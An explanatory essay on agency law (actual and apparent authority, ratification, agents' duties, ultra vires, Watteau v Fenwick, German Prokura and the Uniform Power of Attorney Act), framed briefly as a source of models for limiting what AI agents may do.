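# Agency authority, investment mandates and ultra vires as legal models for limiting what AI agents may do

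## What it means to limit a delegation

Agency law governs cases where one person acts for another in dealings with outsiders. It determines when a shop assistant's sale binds the shop, when a broker's signature binds a client, and who pays when someone acting for another exceeds their authority. Most of it is common law, which judges have built up case by case. American courts rely on a summary of it, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which is a scholarly work, not a statute. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, says that agency doctrine may differ less between common-law countries than doctrine in other fields, so the American wording is a fair first guide to English law.

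An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions for a user, is not a legal agent. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, rules out any machine or computer program, and *AI Agents are not ready* takes the same view of most current settings. The rules of agency therefore apply to AI agents only as models. Desai and Riedl (2026) treat them in roughly this way when they compare software architecture with the legal discipline of a human agent.

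### Two instructions to a buyer

Suppose a bakery owner employs a buyer. She might tell him to "buy this van for at most 20,000" or to "keep the business supplied".

The van instruction leaves the buyer little to decide. It covers one van with one price ceiling, and it ends when he buys the van or the dealer sells it to somebody else. The supply instruction leaves him much more to decide. He has to choose which flour to buy, from which mill, and whether to use cash or credit. He even has to decide whether replacing a broken-down van counts as "supply". The instruction has no stated end, so he also has to judge whether it still holds once the owner has put the bakery up for sale. Then something unforeseen may happen, such as the mill shutting or a wholesaler offering two years' worth of sugar at half price. The owner has neither allowed nor forbidden him to act in such cases, and she probably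 never thought about them.

A longer instruction looks like the obvious cure. Sitkoff (2013) calls curbing discretion in this way an inadequate answer, because a principal can almost never anticipate every contingency, and writing an instruction for each one is nearly always infeasible. (A list long enough to be safe would also leave the owner doing most of the buyer's thinking for him.)

Even the van instruction is incomplete, since it does not mention signing anything. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free online law textbook, gives a similar example, in which a man hires someone to buy first-edition gaming books. The hired buyer may sign the purchase agreement, because a reasonable person would take that to be part of buying. But if the seller is the man's old enemy from school and slips in a clause that sends the man's claims for past bullying to arbitration, the buyer has no authority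 to agree to it. The textbook took the point from a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer had signed an arbitration agreement inside a hospital admission form. The court held that he lacked authority to do so.

### Where authority comes from

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one person shows another that she wants him to act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees. She is the principal and he is the legal agent; either can be a firm. The outsider he deals with, here the van dealer or the mill, is the third party. His mandate is his instructions on what he may do and for what purpose. Lawyers call a buyer with a single errand a special agent and one with a continuing job a general agent. As Kleinberger explains, the agent need not be paid and paperwork is usually unnecessary. The arrangement depends on what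 each side's words and conduct would reasonably convey to the other, not on what either privately meant.

*Actual authority* is what the principal has told the legal agent he may do, expressly or by implication. Under section 2.01, the buyer has actual authority if, when he acts, he believes the owner wants him to take that action, and that belief is reasonable given what she has said or done.

Under Section 2.02, the buyer's authority extends beyond the owner's words. He has express authority for what she spelled out, and implied authority for whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives. In Open Casebook's example, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account. Nearly all the buyer's authority under the supply instruction is implied, so its scope depends heavily on how he reads her purpose. If he knows what she meant, that meaning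 governs. Otherwise he must read her instruction as a reasonable person in his position would, in context, including his duty of loyalty to her.

The owner can narrow the buyer's authority by telling him "no credit", for example, because an express restriction overrides an implied permission. A new instruction takes effect once the buyer has reason to know of it, even if he hasn't read it. In Kleinberger's example, a purchasing agent lets his phone run flat and misses a message telling him to use a different ship. Under section 3.09, authority also ends without any message when circumstances change so much that the buyer should conclude the owner would no longer agree, such as when the bakery he orders flour for closes for good.

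*Apparent authority* depends on what the third party believes. Under section 2.03, a person has this power to affect the principal's legal relations when a third party reasonably believes the person has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Kleinberger gives the example of an art collector who writes to an auction house that his broker may bid for him. The broker has often bid more than $50,000 on his behalf, but this time the collector privately tells the broker to stop at $25,000 an item. That cap limits what the broker may rightfully do, but a higher bid still commits the collector because the auction house doesn't know about the cap. If the baker had sent the van dealer a similar letter, a purchase above her unspoken ceiling of 20,000 would bind her too.

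The third party's belief that an agent has authority must come from something the principal did. A salesman with forged brochures does not bind the insurance company he claims to represent, however convincing he is, if the company did nothing to create that belief. If the principal did create it, apparent authority can continue after the agent's permission ends. Under section 3.11, it lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized.

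*Ratification* is a principal's later approval of an act that was unauthorised when done. Under section 4.01(1) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute quotes in *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, the approved act has the same effect as if the legal agent had acted with actual authority. The approval must be a conscious and affirmative decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events, according to *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

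DeMott's *Ratification* describes a 2008 Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*, that shows how strict courts can be about finding ratification. A lawyer settled his client's accident claim for $25,000 without permission and absconded with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that by taking it he had approved the settlement. The court declined to treat that as ratification without further inquiry into the facts. DeMott also notes that a principal who may approve later holds something like a free option, which disadvantages the third party. The baker, for example, can wait to see whether van prices rise before she decides whether to approve the deal.

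### Duties that come with the role

Some limits on a legal agent apply whether or not the principal writes them down. The agent owes a duty of obedience, which under section 8.09 means staying within his actual authority and following the principal's lawful instructions. DeMott treats the duty to follow instructions as a distinguishing feature of agency, and it binds even people with very wide discretion. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* a Delaware court held that a chief executive may have breached her duty to the company by not following the board's directives on hiring her second-in-command.

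He also owes a duty of care, which means showing the competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show, or more if he claims special skill. Under section 8.01, he owes a duty of loyalty in everything connected with the relationship. The bakery's buyer may not take a commission from the mill, sell the bakery his own flour, set up a rival bakery while still working for this one, or use its property and confidential information for himself. Taking a bribe breaches this duty even if the owner cannot show that it caused her any loss.

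Loyalty also affects how a legal agent should read instructions. "Supplied" could arguably cover buying a year's sugar from a warehouse that belongs to the buyer's cousin. A comment to section 1.01, which Kleinberger reproduces, rules out that reading because a legal agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities for his own benefit or someone else's when the result does not serve the purposes he knows the principal has. The comment adds that without this rule, every gap in an instruction would be a risk for the principal, and she would hesitate to grant discretion at all.

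The parties can adjust some of this by agreement. DeMott notes that a contract may raise or lower the standard of care. The duty of loyalty is harder to waive. Under section 8.06, the principal must consent to a specific act, or to a type of transaction she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course, and the legal agent must have told her the material facts and dealt with her fairly. A general clause excusing whatever he chooses to do would not meet these requirements.

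### Authority and capacity

Authority is what this legal agent may do, while capacity is what the principal can validly do, whoever acts for her. The baker, as an individual adult, can buy a van for any lawful reason. But suppose the principal is a company that its constitution and the law confine to baking, and its buyer signs for a van to start a taxi service. Even if he followed the board's orders exactly, that would not make the purchase valid, because the board had no power to order it.

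*Ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", describes an act outside the capacity of a company or public body. A company's buyer who pays 23,000 for a van when his ceiling is 20,000 has exceeded his authority, but the purchase is not ultra vires, because the company itself had the capacity to buy the van at that price.

Section 3.04 of the Restatement leaves the capacity of organisations to the law that governs each kind of body. That law also determines how a lack of capacity affects outsiders. But under section 3.08(3), when an organisation loses the capacity to do an act, its legal agents lose their actual authority to do it.

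The distinction between authority and capacity matters most when the owner tries to approve a purchase afterwards. Approval can cure a lack of authority, but not a lack of capacity that persists, because ratifying also requires capacity. Countries differ on whether a company that later acquires the missing power can ratify. DeMott reports that American, French, Belgian and Dutch law require capacity when the principal ratifies, while English and Scots law also require that the principal had it when the agent acted. On the agency rules alone, a company that widened its powers in June could ratify the purchase of a taxi van in May under the American rule but not under the English one.

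### Four ways to word a limit

A principal who wants to confine a legal agent has roughly four kinds of wording to choose from, and most real mandates mix them:

- **By listed act:** "buy this van", or "buy flour, sugar, yeast and fuel, and nothing else".
- **By purpose:** "keep the business supplied".
- **By amount or risk:** "at most 20,000", or "never owe suppliers more than a month's takings".
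- **By standard of conduct:** "buy as a careful baker would, and in my interest".

The van instruction combines a listed act with a maximum amount. Anyone who reads it, including a judge years later, can tell whether the buyer followed it. The drawback of a list is that it covers only what its author thought of. If the van fails its inspection and a better one is for sale beside it at 18,000, the buyer has to go back and ask. A maximum amount is nearly as easy to check and works better in unforeseen cases, since it allows any purchase below the limit. But it doesn't prevent a foolish purchase at 19,999, and a buyer can get around a limit on each order by splitting one large order into several.

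People limit a delegation by purpose because a purpose can be applied to new circumstances. That flexibility also means two honest people can disagree about whether an act served the purpose, and an owner who thinks the buyer strayed from it has to argue about what "supplied" was meant to achieve. A standard of conduct covers the widest range of acts, including ones that neither the owner nor the buyer imagined, but the buyer may not know for certain whether he met it until a court has reviewed what he did.

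The owner has to write the list and the ceiling herself, but duties of loyalty and care come with the relationship. Sitkoff (2024) finds both as general duties, alongside subsidiary rules, in every fiduciary relationship (one in which the law requires a person to serve another's interests). A court would therefore read the supply instruction together with a standard of conduct that the owner never mentioned.

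### When the buyer oversteps

If the buyer signs for the van at 23,000, and the dealer had the owner's letter but did not know about the ceiling, the contract binds the owner. She must pay the dealer, and she may then claim her loss from the buyer. Kleinberger distinguishes the *right* to bind a principal from the *power* to do so. The buyer had the power but not the right, so he wronged the owner by using it.

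If the dealer had only the buyer's own assurances to rely on, there is no apparent authority, and the contract does not bind the owner unless she ratifies it. The dealer must seek any remedy from the buyer. Comparative lawyers call such a person a *falsus procurator*, or false agent. DeMott counts apparent authority and the false agent's liability among the foundational doctrines for acts done without actual authority.

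The third possible result is that the act is void, which means the contract never existed in law, so neither side can enforce it. This is the classic effect of a strict limit on capacity, as with the baking company and its taxi van.

In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley defends the rule that a purchase the owner forbade can still bind her. She argues that a person who chooses to do business through someone else, and takes the benefits, should also bear the foreseeable consequences. An unauthorised contract is foreseeable when outsiders would be likely to make it with the agent, given the circumstances of his job. The test easily covers a van at 23,000 but not a yacht. Dalley anticipates the objection that merely hiring someone is a background condition of the loss, too remote to be its cause. She replies that it is an abnormal background condition. Without the buyer, the owner would have dealt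 with the dealer herself, and agency law puts her back in that position.

Which of these results applies also determines who has reason to watch the limit. If the sale would be void, the dealer will want to read the company's constitution before signing. If the sale binds the owner anyway, the dealer need not check the limit, and the owner has to pick her buyer carefully and check his orders. If only the buyer is liable, the dealer's claim is worth no more than the buyer can pay.

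## General and special agents: the hotel manager who bought cigars

In the bakery example, the owner's private price ceiling did not bind the van dealer because she had written to him about her buyer. *Watteau v. Fenwick*, which an English court decided in December 1892, is a harder case because the seller had received no letter and had never heard of the principal. The court still made the principal pay, and lawyers have argued about the reason ever since.

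### The Victoria Hotel

A man named Humble ran a beerhouse called the Victoria Hotel in Stockton-on-Tees, England. He transferred the business to a firm of brewers and stayed on as their manager. A customer would not have noticed the change, because the licence and the sign over the door remained in Humble's name. His agreement with the brewers limited what he could buy to a clear list, bottled ales and mineral waters, and the brewers themselves had to supply all other goods for the house.

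Over some years Humble nevertheless ordered cigars, Bovril (a beef extract) and other goods from Watteau, who gave credit to Humble alone. When Watteau learned who owned the business, he sued the brewers. The county court judge allowed his claim only for the cigars and Bovril, which came to £22 12s 6d, and the brewers appealed.

Their barrister, Finlay, argued that a principal has to pay for forbidden purchases only if he has held the buyer out as his agent. A brewer who trades under his own name through a manager puts his own credit behind that manager, so he must pay even when the manager disobeys. Finlay said these brewers had not done that, so Watteau could sue them only if he proved that Humble had actual authority to buy cigars. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked whether a seller could sue an undisclosed principal (one he had not known existed) after discovering him. Finlay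 replied that he could, but only for acts within the agent's authority.

Houghton, for Watteau, relied on an earlier case, *Edmunds v. Bushell*, in which a manager ran his principal's business under the manager's own name with "and Co." added. His agreement barred him from accepting bills of exchange, which are tradeable undertakings to pay, but he accepted one anyway. The court held the principal liable to a later holder of the bill who knew nothing of the arrangement.

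Mr Justice Wills wrote the judgment, and Coleridge agreed. Wills held that once a seller has established who the real principal is, that principal is liable for every act "within the authority usually confided to an agent of that character", whatever the principal and agent have privately arranged. Beerhouses usually dealt in cigars, so the ban was no defence. (Wills described it more narrowly, as a ban on buying cigars on credit, but the difference did not affect the result.) If secret restrictions counted, they would defeat every seller who learned only afterwards that he had been dealing with an agent. Wills also compared the brewers to a dormant partner, who has a share in a firm but takes no active part in it. A private agreement between the partners does not protect the dormant partner from debts that the active partner runs up in the ordinary course of business.

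### Why apparent authority does not fit

Watteau could not rely on apparent authority, because he never believed that Humble was acting for somebody else. He thought Humble owned the Victoria Hotel, and an owner buying for himself needs nobody's authority. The brewers helped to cause this mistake by leaving Humble's name over the door, but that gave Watteau no reason to think Humble was their agent.

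The other familiar grounds do not support the result either. Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, considers each of them. Humble had no actual authority, because the brewers had expressly told him not to make such purchases. Estoppel, which stops a person from denying an appearance that he created or carelessly failed to correct, might have helped Watteau, but on Rasmusen's reading he would have recovered only what the goods had cost him, not their price. Nor had the brewers ratified the purchases. Rogers, in *A Case harshly treated?* (2004), adds that they could not have done so, since Humble had never claimed to be buying as an agent.

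Rogers names Goodhart and Hamson (1931) and Hornby (1961) among the scholars who have classed the case as one of apparent authority. He rejects their view because nobody can appear to act for a principal if the other side does not know the principal exists. He says Humble had "usual authority", meaning the authority that normally goes with a hotel licensee's position.

### Continuing jobs and single errands

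The American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Agency* (1958) made the agent's position part of its rules. According to DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* (2014), section 3 defined a general agent as one authorised to conduct "a series of transactions involving a continuity of service". A special agent conducts a single transaction, or a series without that continuity. If the bakery owner sends her buyer out for a van, and a year later for an oven, he is a special agent both times. Humble, who ran a beerhouse from day to day, was plainly a general agent.

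Under section 161, a general agent's forbidden act could still bind the principal if the third party reasonably believed the agent had authority for it and had no notice that he lacked it. Section 195 dealt separately with a manager who, like Humble, appeared to own the business. The owner was liable for transactions usual in such a business if the manager made them on the owner's account.

Section 161 makes most sense from the seller's point of view. Someone who supplies a shop every week judges the manager's powers by his job, because the supplier can see what the job is but not what the owner has told him. The supplier could ask the owner to confirm each order, but the owner would then gain little from having a manager place them.

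The United States Supreme Court had applied the same idea to cotton in *Butler v. Maples* (1869). A principal had sent an agent to buy cotton in a certain region from whichever sellers the agent chose. The court classed this as a general agency because it covered a whole department of business rather than a few specified purchases. According to Rasmusen, the agent bought 144 bales at 40 cents a pound in 1863, and 90 burned before they could be loaded onto a boat. His instructions were to pay 30 cents on average and to leave ownership with the seller until delivery at Memphis. If he had followed them, the seller would have borne the loss from the fire. The seller knew of neither instruction, and the principal had to pay for the burnt cotton.

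A principal is usually not bound when a special agent exceeds the limits of her authority. In an example from Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, Sam hires an estate broker, Alberta, to find a buyer for his land at no less than $150,000. Alberta finds Bob, who agrees to pay $160,000, and she signs the contract of sale. Although the price is above Sam's minimum, her signature does not bind him, because he hired her to find a buyer for the land, not to sell it. Bob has little ground for complaint, since people do not generally expect a broker hired for a single task to sell the land herself, and so he had reason to check with Sam.

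Calling an agent general or special does not settle every case, however. In the earlier auction example, the collector's letter would have bound him to a price above his secret cap even if he had hired the broker for a single sale. When the Institute was preparing its first Restatement in 1928, one adviser, Frederick Green, called the distinction important only as evidence of the position an agent holds. Another, Judge Beach, doubted that there was any real distinction. The Restatement (Third) adopted their view and dropped the formal definitions. Its commentary notes that many courts still use the two terms, but puts more weight on the circumstances that lead courts to use them.

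### The third bottle

DeMott used the minutes of those 1928 meetings to trace how American lawyers tried to explain results like Watteau's. The advisers tested their rules on the case of a grocery owner who tells his manager not to buy sugar. The manager buys some anyway from a seller who has never heard of the shop, and assures the seller that he has authority. Floyd Mechem, the scholar then in charge of the drafting, thought the owner was not liable. Warren Seavey, one of his advisers, thought the owner was liable, and two others agreed. The Institute's director was not prepared to answer.

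Then they changed the facts so that the manager ran the grocery under his own name, as Humble had run the hotel. This time everyone who answered held the owner liable, though Mechem did not answer. Oddly, they agreed more readily on this case, which ordinary doctrine explains less well, and they gave different reasons. Two advisers relied on the appearance the owner had created by presenting the manager to the world as someone with an owner's powers. Seavey and two others argued more broadly that whoever controls a business and benefits from it should pay for the consequences one would expect from running it.

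The group used the name "the third bottle" for cases in which courts held a principal liable for an agent who had disobeyed orders, even though actual authority, apparent authority and estoppel did not seem to explain the liability. Seavey pressed Mechem to recognise these cases as a separate ground of liability. Mechem refused because he thought this interfered with the principal's rights. He died in December 1928 with the dispute unresolved, and Seavey took over the project.

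The third category got an official name only in 1956, at a meeting on the second Restatement. Seavey's draft called it "derivative agency power". Philip Mechem, Floyd's son and a critic of the idea, proposed "anomalous agency power". Seavey replied, "I know, because you do not like it." The meeting settled on *inherent agency power*. Section 8A of the published text defined it as a power "derived not from authority, apparent authority or estoppel, but solely from the agency relation", which exists to protect people who deal with an agent or are harmed by one. The commentary applied it to three different cases: a general manager who exceeds a private limit, an undisclosed principal whose manager seems to own the business, and an employer who is liable for injuries that employees cause.

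The Restatement (Third) abandoned the doctrine of inherent agency power in 2006. DeMott was responsible for drafting it as its Reporter, so her account partly defends her own decision. Her chief practical objection is that the doctrine could bind a principal even to an outsider who had been warned. In *Menard v. Dage-MTI*, an Indiana case from 2000, a company's president made a contract without the board's approval. The other side knew from earlier dealings that he had needed specific approval for similar transactions, and nothing had happened since to suggest that his powers had grown. The court relied on the doctrine to hold the company to the contract. DeMott observes that, under this approach, a company would have to keep reminding the people it deals with that its old restrictions still apply.

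*Menard* may be more a misapplication of the rule than a fair test of it. According to the Third Restatement's notes, the result went further than the 1958 wording supported. Section 161 required that the third party have no notice, but the general definition in section 8A has no such condition, so a court that starts there can easily miss it.

DeMott's second objection is that section 8A names the power without justifying it. Saying that the brewers must pay because of the agency relation doesn't explain why that relation should make them liable for a cigar bill. Section 8A also put an employer's liability for an employee's careless driving under the same heading as a principal's liability on a contract, which obscured the different reasons for each.

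She also thinks the doctrine largely compensated for a definition that was too narrow. Neither of the first two Restatements defined the "manifestation" by which a principal creates apparent authority, and in 1956 Seavey resisted wording under which placing an agent in a position would be enough. The Third Restatement counts such a placement as a manifestation. A grocer who appoints a general manager thereby tells suppliers that the manager may do what grocery managers customarily do. If the grocer has privately forbidden the manager to buy sugar, a supplier who knows he is dealing with the grocer's manager can still rely on apparent authority, so the separate doctrine is unnecessary.

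### What section 2.06 does instead

That fix does not help Watteau, who did not know that the manager was acting for someone else. Section 2.06 of the Third Restatement covers his situation with two rules for undisclosed principals.

The first applies when the principal has notice of what the agent is doing and that it might lead others to change their position. If he takes no reasonable steps to tell them the facts, he is liable to a third party who justifiably relies on the agent and loses by it. Watteau might have won on this ground if the brewers had noticed unfamiliar cigar boxes behind the bar. That is plausible because the deliveries went on for years, but the judgment contains no finding about it.

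Under the second rule, regardless of what the principal noticed, an undisclosed principal may not rely on instructions that cut the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably believe it to be "if the principal had been disclosed". A court must therefore ask whether a cigar seller who knew that Humble managed the beerhouse for Fenwick and Company, the brewers, would reasonably think he could order cigars for it. Wills accepted that cigars were a normal part of the trade, so the answer is very probably yes, and the brewers would have to pay, as they did in 1892. The rule rests on the expectations of people who deal with a business that the hidden owner has set up this way.

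The imagined sign could change the result for other goods. A seller who knew that brewers owned the house might expect them to supply its draught beer. If Humble had bought draught beer from a rival brewery, the rival might struggle to show that a manager in his position would normally have authority to do so. Whether a secret limit holds under section 2.06 therefore depends partly on how common such limits are in the trade.

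### Courts that declined to follow the case

Few judges have welcomed the case in the later decisions that Rogers collected. In *Jerome v. Bentley* (1952), an English judge, Donovan, found its reasoning difficult to apply. He did not follow it, because Humble had at least been an agent and the man in *Jerome* had not. In *Rhodian River Shipping v. Halla* (1984), Bingham could not easily identify the decision's principle and said he would be "extremely wary of applying this doctrine, if it exists". A Canadian appeal court went further in *Sign-O-Lite Plastics v. Metropolitan Life* (1990). It was astonished that trial judges still had to deal with such a doubtful authority, and held that the case was not part of the province's law. Rogers concludes that the case is no longer law in Canada generally, but the passage he quotes does not support so broad a claim.

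Rogers found only one decision that followed *Watteau v. Fenwick*, which was *Kinahan v. Parry* in 1910. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision a year later because there had been no agency, but it did not criticise *Watteau*. No English court had overruled *Watteau* when Rogers wrote, so it was still good law, although judges avoided using it.

Much of the criticism concerns how Wills reached his result. He did not mention *Miles v. McIlwraith* (1883), in which, according to Rogers, the court refused to make an undisclosed principal liable for acts beyond his agent's authority. His comparison with partners is also weak, because a dormant partner is liable to the same extent as the active one, while a seller who discovers an undisclosed principal must choose between suing him and suing the agent. Rogers accepts that the reasoning is flawed but defends the result.

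### Who should bear the loss

The economic defence of the result starts from the cost of preventing mistakes. In Rasmusen's model, a principal wants goods that are worth *V* to him and cost the seller *K* to produce. He hires an agent at a cost of *A*, which is less than it would cost him to do the buying himself. With some probability *f* the agent orders the wrong goods, which are worth *X* less to the principal. Care by the principal (costing *p*) and care by the seller (costing *t*) both lower that probability, with diminishing returns. The total gain from the transaction is:

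(*V* − *K*) − *f*(*p*, *t*) × *X* − *A* − *p* − *t*

As long as the principal still finds an agent worth hiring, the legal rule affects only how much care the principal and the seller take. The seller has no reason to be careful if unauthorised contracts always bind the principal, and the principal has no reason to be careful if they never do. Splitting the loss gives each side some incentive, but too little. Businesses often contract around awkward legal rules, but the parties can't reliably do so here because the agent whose errors are the problem is also the person negotiating for the principal. Rasmusen therefore falls back on a rule of thumb from accident law that puts the loss on whoever could have avoided it with less effort or expense.

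That will usually be the principal, who picks the agent, sets his pay and decides how closely to watch him. He can also warn suppliers about a restriction. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the manager will place forbidden orders in a given year, which would cost the brewers £20, and that a £1 inspection cuts the chance to one in fifty. The inspection is worth making because it reduces the expected loss by £1.60, from £2 to 40p. To get the same protection, a cigar seller would have to investigate who really owned every public house he supplied. Rasmusen considers Watteau's case an especially strong one for holding the principal liable, because the seller did not know there was an agent to check on.

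Rogers also quotes Cohen (1998), who points out that the opposite rule would allow a fraud in which a hidden principal hires a penniless manager to buy on credit, denies authorising the purchases, and secretly shares the goods with him.

The objection is that Watteau received more than he had agreed to. He judged Humble's credit, accepted the risk that Humble would not pay, and then gained a firm of brewers as a debtor. Had Humble really owned the hotel and gone bankrupt, Watteau would have had to claim alongside the other creditors. Finlay came close to making this objection in court. The prevention argument does not answer it, because even if the brewers could easily have stopped the purchases, it does not follow that Watteau relied on them.

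Tettenborn's defence of the case (1998), which Rogers reports, offers a better answer. The brewers made Humble appear to own the business. A supplier who gives a publican credit is likely to assume that the stock, takings and goodwill could be used to pay the bill, but here they belonged to the brewers. If the brewers could keep the business and disclaim its debts, their own arrangement would have left Watteau with a worse debtor than he thought he had. This reply is strongest against a hidden owner who leaves someone else's name over the door. The objection keeps some force when the seller would have trusted Humble personally, with or without a hotel. Limiting such a seller to the cost of his goods, as Rasmusen thinks estoppel would, might be a fairer compromise than awarding him the full price.

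### A German manager's registered powers

Under the common-law rule, a seller must work out what is usual for a manager of a given kind. German law removes most of that guesswork for one class of manager. Under sections 48 to 50 of the German Commercial Code, the owner of a commercial business can grant someone *Prokura*, a power to represent the business. The statute fixes the extent of this power. The owner must grant *Prokura* expressly and enter it in the commercial register, where outsiders can look it up.

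Section 49 gives the holder of a Prokura power to do everything, in court and out of it, that running a commercial business involves. This covers commercial business in general, not just the owner's kind, so the holder of a brewery's Prokura can buy cigars even if breweries don't usually do so. The holder needs a special grant to sell or mortgage land. Under section 50, restrictions that the owner adds privately have no effect against third parties, expressly including those that limit the power to certain transactions, circumstances, periods or places.

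The owner can still limit the power against outsiders in a few ways. He can require two holders to act together, or confine it to one branch if his branches trade under different names. German courts also refuse to protect an outsider who colludes with the manager against the owner, or to whom the manager's abuse of the power was obvious. Otherwise a private list like Humble's would affect only the owner and the manager, and the owner would have to seek compensation from the manager for breaking it.

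Prokura depends on a visible principal, because the holder signs for the business and indicates his position when he does. Prokura alone would therefore not have settled the dispute over the Victoria Hotel, where Humble traded as if he owned it. An owner who wants private limits to have more effect against outsiders can grant a lesser commercial authority under section 54 of the Code. Those limits bind an outsider who knew or should have known of them, much as a general agent's restrictions bind an American supplier who had notice of them.

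## Powers of attorney: acts that a general grant does not cover

In Watteau v Fenwick, the seller had no way of seeing the brewers' ban on their manager buying cigars. A power of attorney puts an agent's authority in writing, where outsiders can read it. The principal authorises someone to act for her, usually over her money and property, and the agent shows the document to a bank or a buyer as proof. The agent need not be a lawyer and is usually a relative.

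### The older rules

Common-law courts read powers of attorney strictly. In *Bryant, Powis and Bryant v. La Banque du Peuple* (1893), the Privy Council held that an agent's act had to fall within the "four corners" of the document, either in express terms or by necessary implication. Courts took closing words such as "and do all other acts" to cover only what the listed tasks required. Careful lawyers therefore listed every transaction the agent might need, because a bank had good reason to refuse one that was not listed.

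Another common-law rule ended the agent's authority when the principal lost the mental capacity to manage her affairs, because she could no longer supervise or dismiss him. But many people sign a power of attorney in case they develop dementia, and under this rule the document lost its effect once they lost capacity. The family then had to ask a court to appoint a guardian.

A *durable* power of attorney continues after the principal loses capacity. The Uniform Law Commission's *Summary of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) traces the idea to 1969, when its supporters wanted a cheap alternative to trusts and guardianship. State legislatures agreed, and durable powers came into wide use in every American jurisdiction.

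Durability also removes the safeguard of the principal's supervision. Unlike the bakery owner, a principal who has lost capacity can't narrow her instructions, check the accounts or ratify a mistake, so she has to set the limits beforehand and somebody else has to enforce them.

### A short grant with a long meaning

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (now the Uniform Law Commission), a body of lawyers appointed by the states, drafted the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) as a model law that each state may enact, alter or ignore. The Conference drew on a national survey, mostly of lawyers who handle wills and the affairs of older people, which received 371 replies. Sixty-three percent of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting others to accept a power of attorney, and another 17 percent reported frequent difficulty. Hook and Johnson, in *The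 Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, identify the desire for wider acceptance as the main reason for the move from common law to statute.

The Act makes every power of attorney durable unless the document provides otherwise (section 104). It also largely replaces strict reading with statutory definitions. If the principal grants general authority over "real property", section 202 gives the agent all the powers listed in section 204, from buying, leasing and mortgaging land to applying for planning permits. The principal can limit any of these powers in her own words.

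She can also grant authority to do "all acts that a principal could do", a phrase that gives the agent powers a nineteenth-century lawyer needed pages to set out. Under section 201(c), it grants the general authority described in sections 204 to 216, which cover land, goods, shares, options, banking, businesses, insurance, inheritances, lawsuits, family maintenance, government benefits, retirement plans and taxes. Section 203 adds incidental powers for each subject, such as making contracts and hiring advisers, and ends with "any lawful act" connected with that subject.

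### What section 201 withholds

"All acts" does not mean all acts, however. Under section 201(a), the agent may do the following only if the document expressly allows it:

- create, amend, revoke or end a trust that takes effect during the principal's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, which give the whole of a jointly owned asset to the owner who lives longest
- create or change a beneficiary designation, such as the name on a life insurance policy
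- delegate his authority to someone else
- waive the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, which goes on paying one spouse after the other dies
- exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for others and is free to delegate
- exercise authority over the content of her electronic messages (optional for states)
- disclaim property, for example by refusing an inheritance (also optional)

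According to the official comments, the list exists because these acts can endanger the principal's property and her plans for who will inherit it. A gift, a waived annuity or a refused inheritance makes her poorer with nothing in return, unlike a sale of shares, which at least brings in the price. Trusts, survivorship rights and beneficiary designations can pass property outside a will. An agent who changes the beneficiary of an insurance policy can therefore redirect a large sum without altering the principal's bank balance, and her family may find out only after her death.

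Delegation fits the stated reason less well. It costs the principal nothing by itself, but it can put her savings in the hands of somebody she never chose. The comments do not treat it as inherently improper and suggest allowing it while the agent is temporarily unavailable. If the principal is a trustee, her fiduciary powers exist for other people's benefit, so her agent can have no more freedom than the terms of the trust give her. The drafters added the item on electronic messages in 2016 to match a separate uniform law on digital assets, which also requires an express grant.

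The drafters accepted that a principal may need any of these acts to carry out her plans, so they left her free to authorise them, ideally after taking advice. The Act's optional form lists the acts below a warning, and she is to initial only those she wants to allow. The Act is stricter on some points than the Conference's own 1988 model form, under which general authority over insurance included naming a beneficiary.

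### A son with a general grant

Suppose the bakery owner has retired and been widowed. She signs a notarised power of attorney that gives her son authority to do all acts she could do, and adds nothing else. Two years later she has dementia. The son pays her bills, sells some of her shares and gives $50,000 to her niece. Then he takes a job abroad and appoints a neighbour to act in his place.

The agent may pay the principal's bills. Section 208 lets him withdraw money from her bank, section 213 covers her ordinary living and care costs, and section 216 covers her taxes. Section 206 lets him sell her shares. He is not liable merely because their price doubles the following month, though he might be if he sold them carelessly.

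The gift is unauthorised, because section 201(a)(2) requires an express grant of authority to make gifts, and "all acts" does not include the authority in section 217, which covers them. Even if his mother had added "and make gifts", section 217 would by default cap gifts to each recipient at the annual federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026. To allow the full $50,000, she would have had to raise the cap in the document. The son would also have to show that the gift was consistent with her known objectives or, if he didn't know them, with her best interest.

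The answer could change if the $50,000 paid the niece's university fees. Section 213 covers appropriate education for people the principal has customarily supported, as part of maintaining their usual standard of living, and it expressly separates this authority from the rules on gifts. If the baker had paid the niece's school fees for years, the son might be entitled to keep paying. A relative who suspects him would have to check what the baker used to pay for, as well as the bank statement.

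He may not appoint the neighbour, because section 201(a)(5) withholds the power to delegate. Section 203 lets him hire a lawyer, an accountant or an investment manager with discretion to trade, but he remains the agent and must choose and monitor them carefully. His mother could have named the neighbour as a successor under section 111, to take over if her son resigned. She could also have authorised her son to delegate. The neighbour would then have owed her an agent's duties, because the Act's definition of "agent" includes a delegate.

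Under section 117, the son must restore his mother's property to the value it would have had without the violation. Whether she can also recover the money from the niece depends on other law.

### The son's duties

Section 114 imposes some duties that the document cannot remove. The son must follow his mother's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within the authority granted. Putting her expectations first protects her choices. If he knows she always meant to spend heavily on keeping her own house, he shouldn't move her somewhere cheaper merely because a prudent stranger would.

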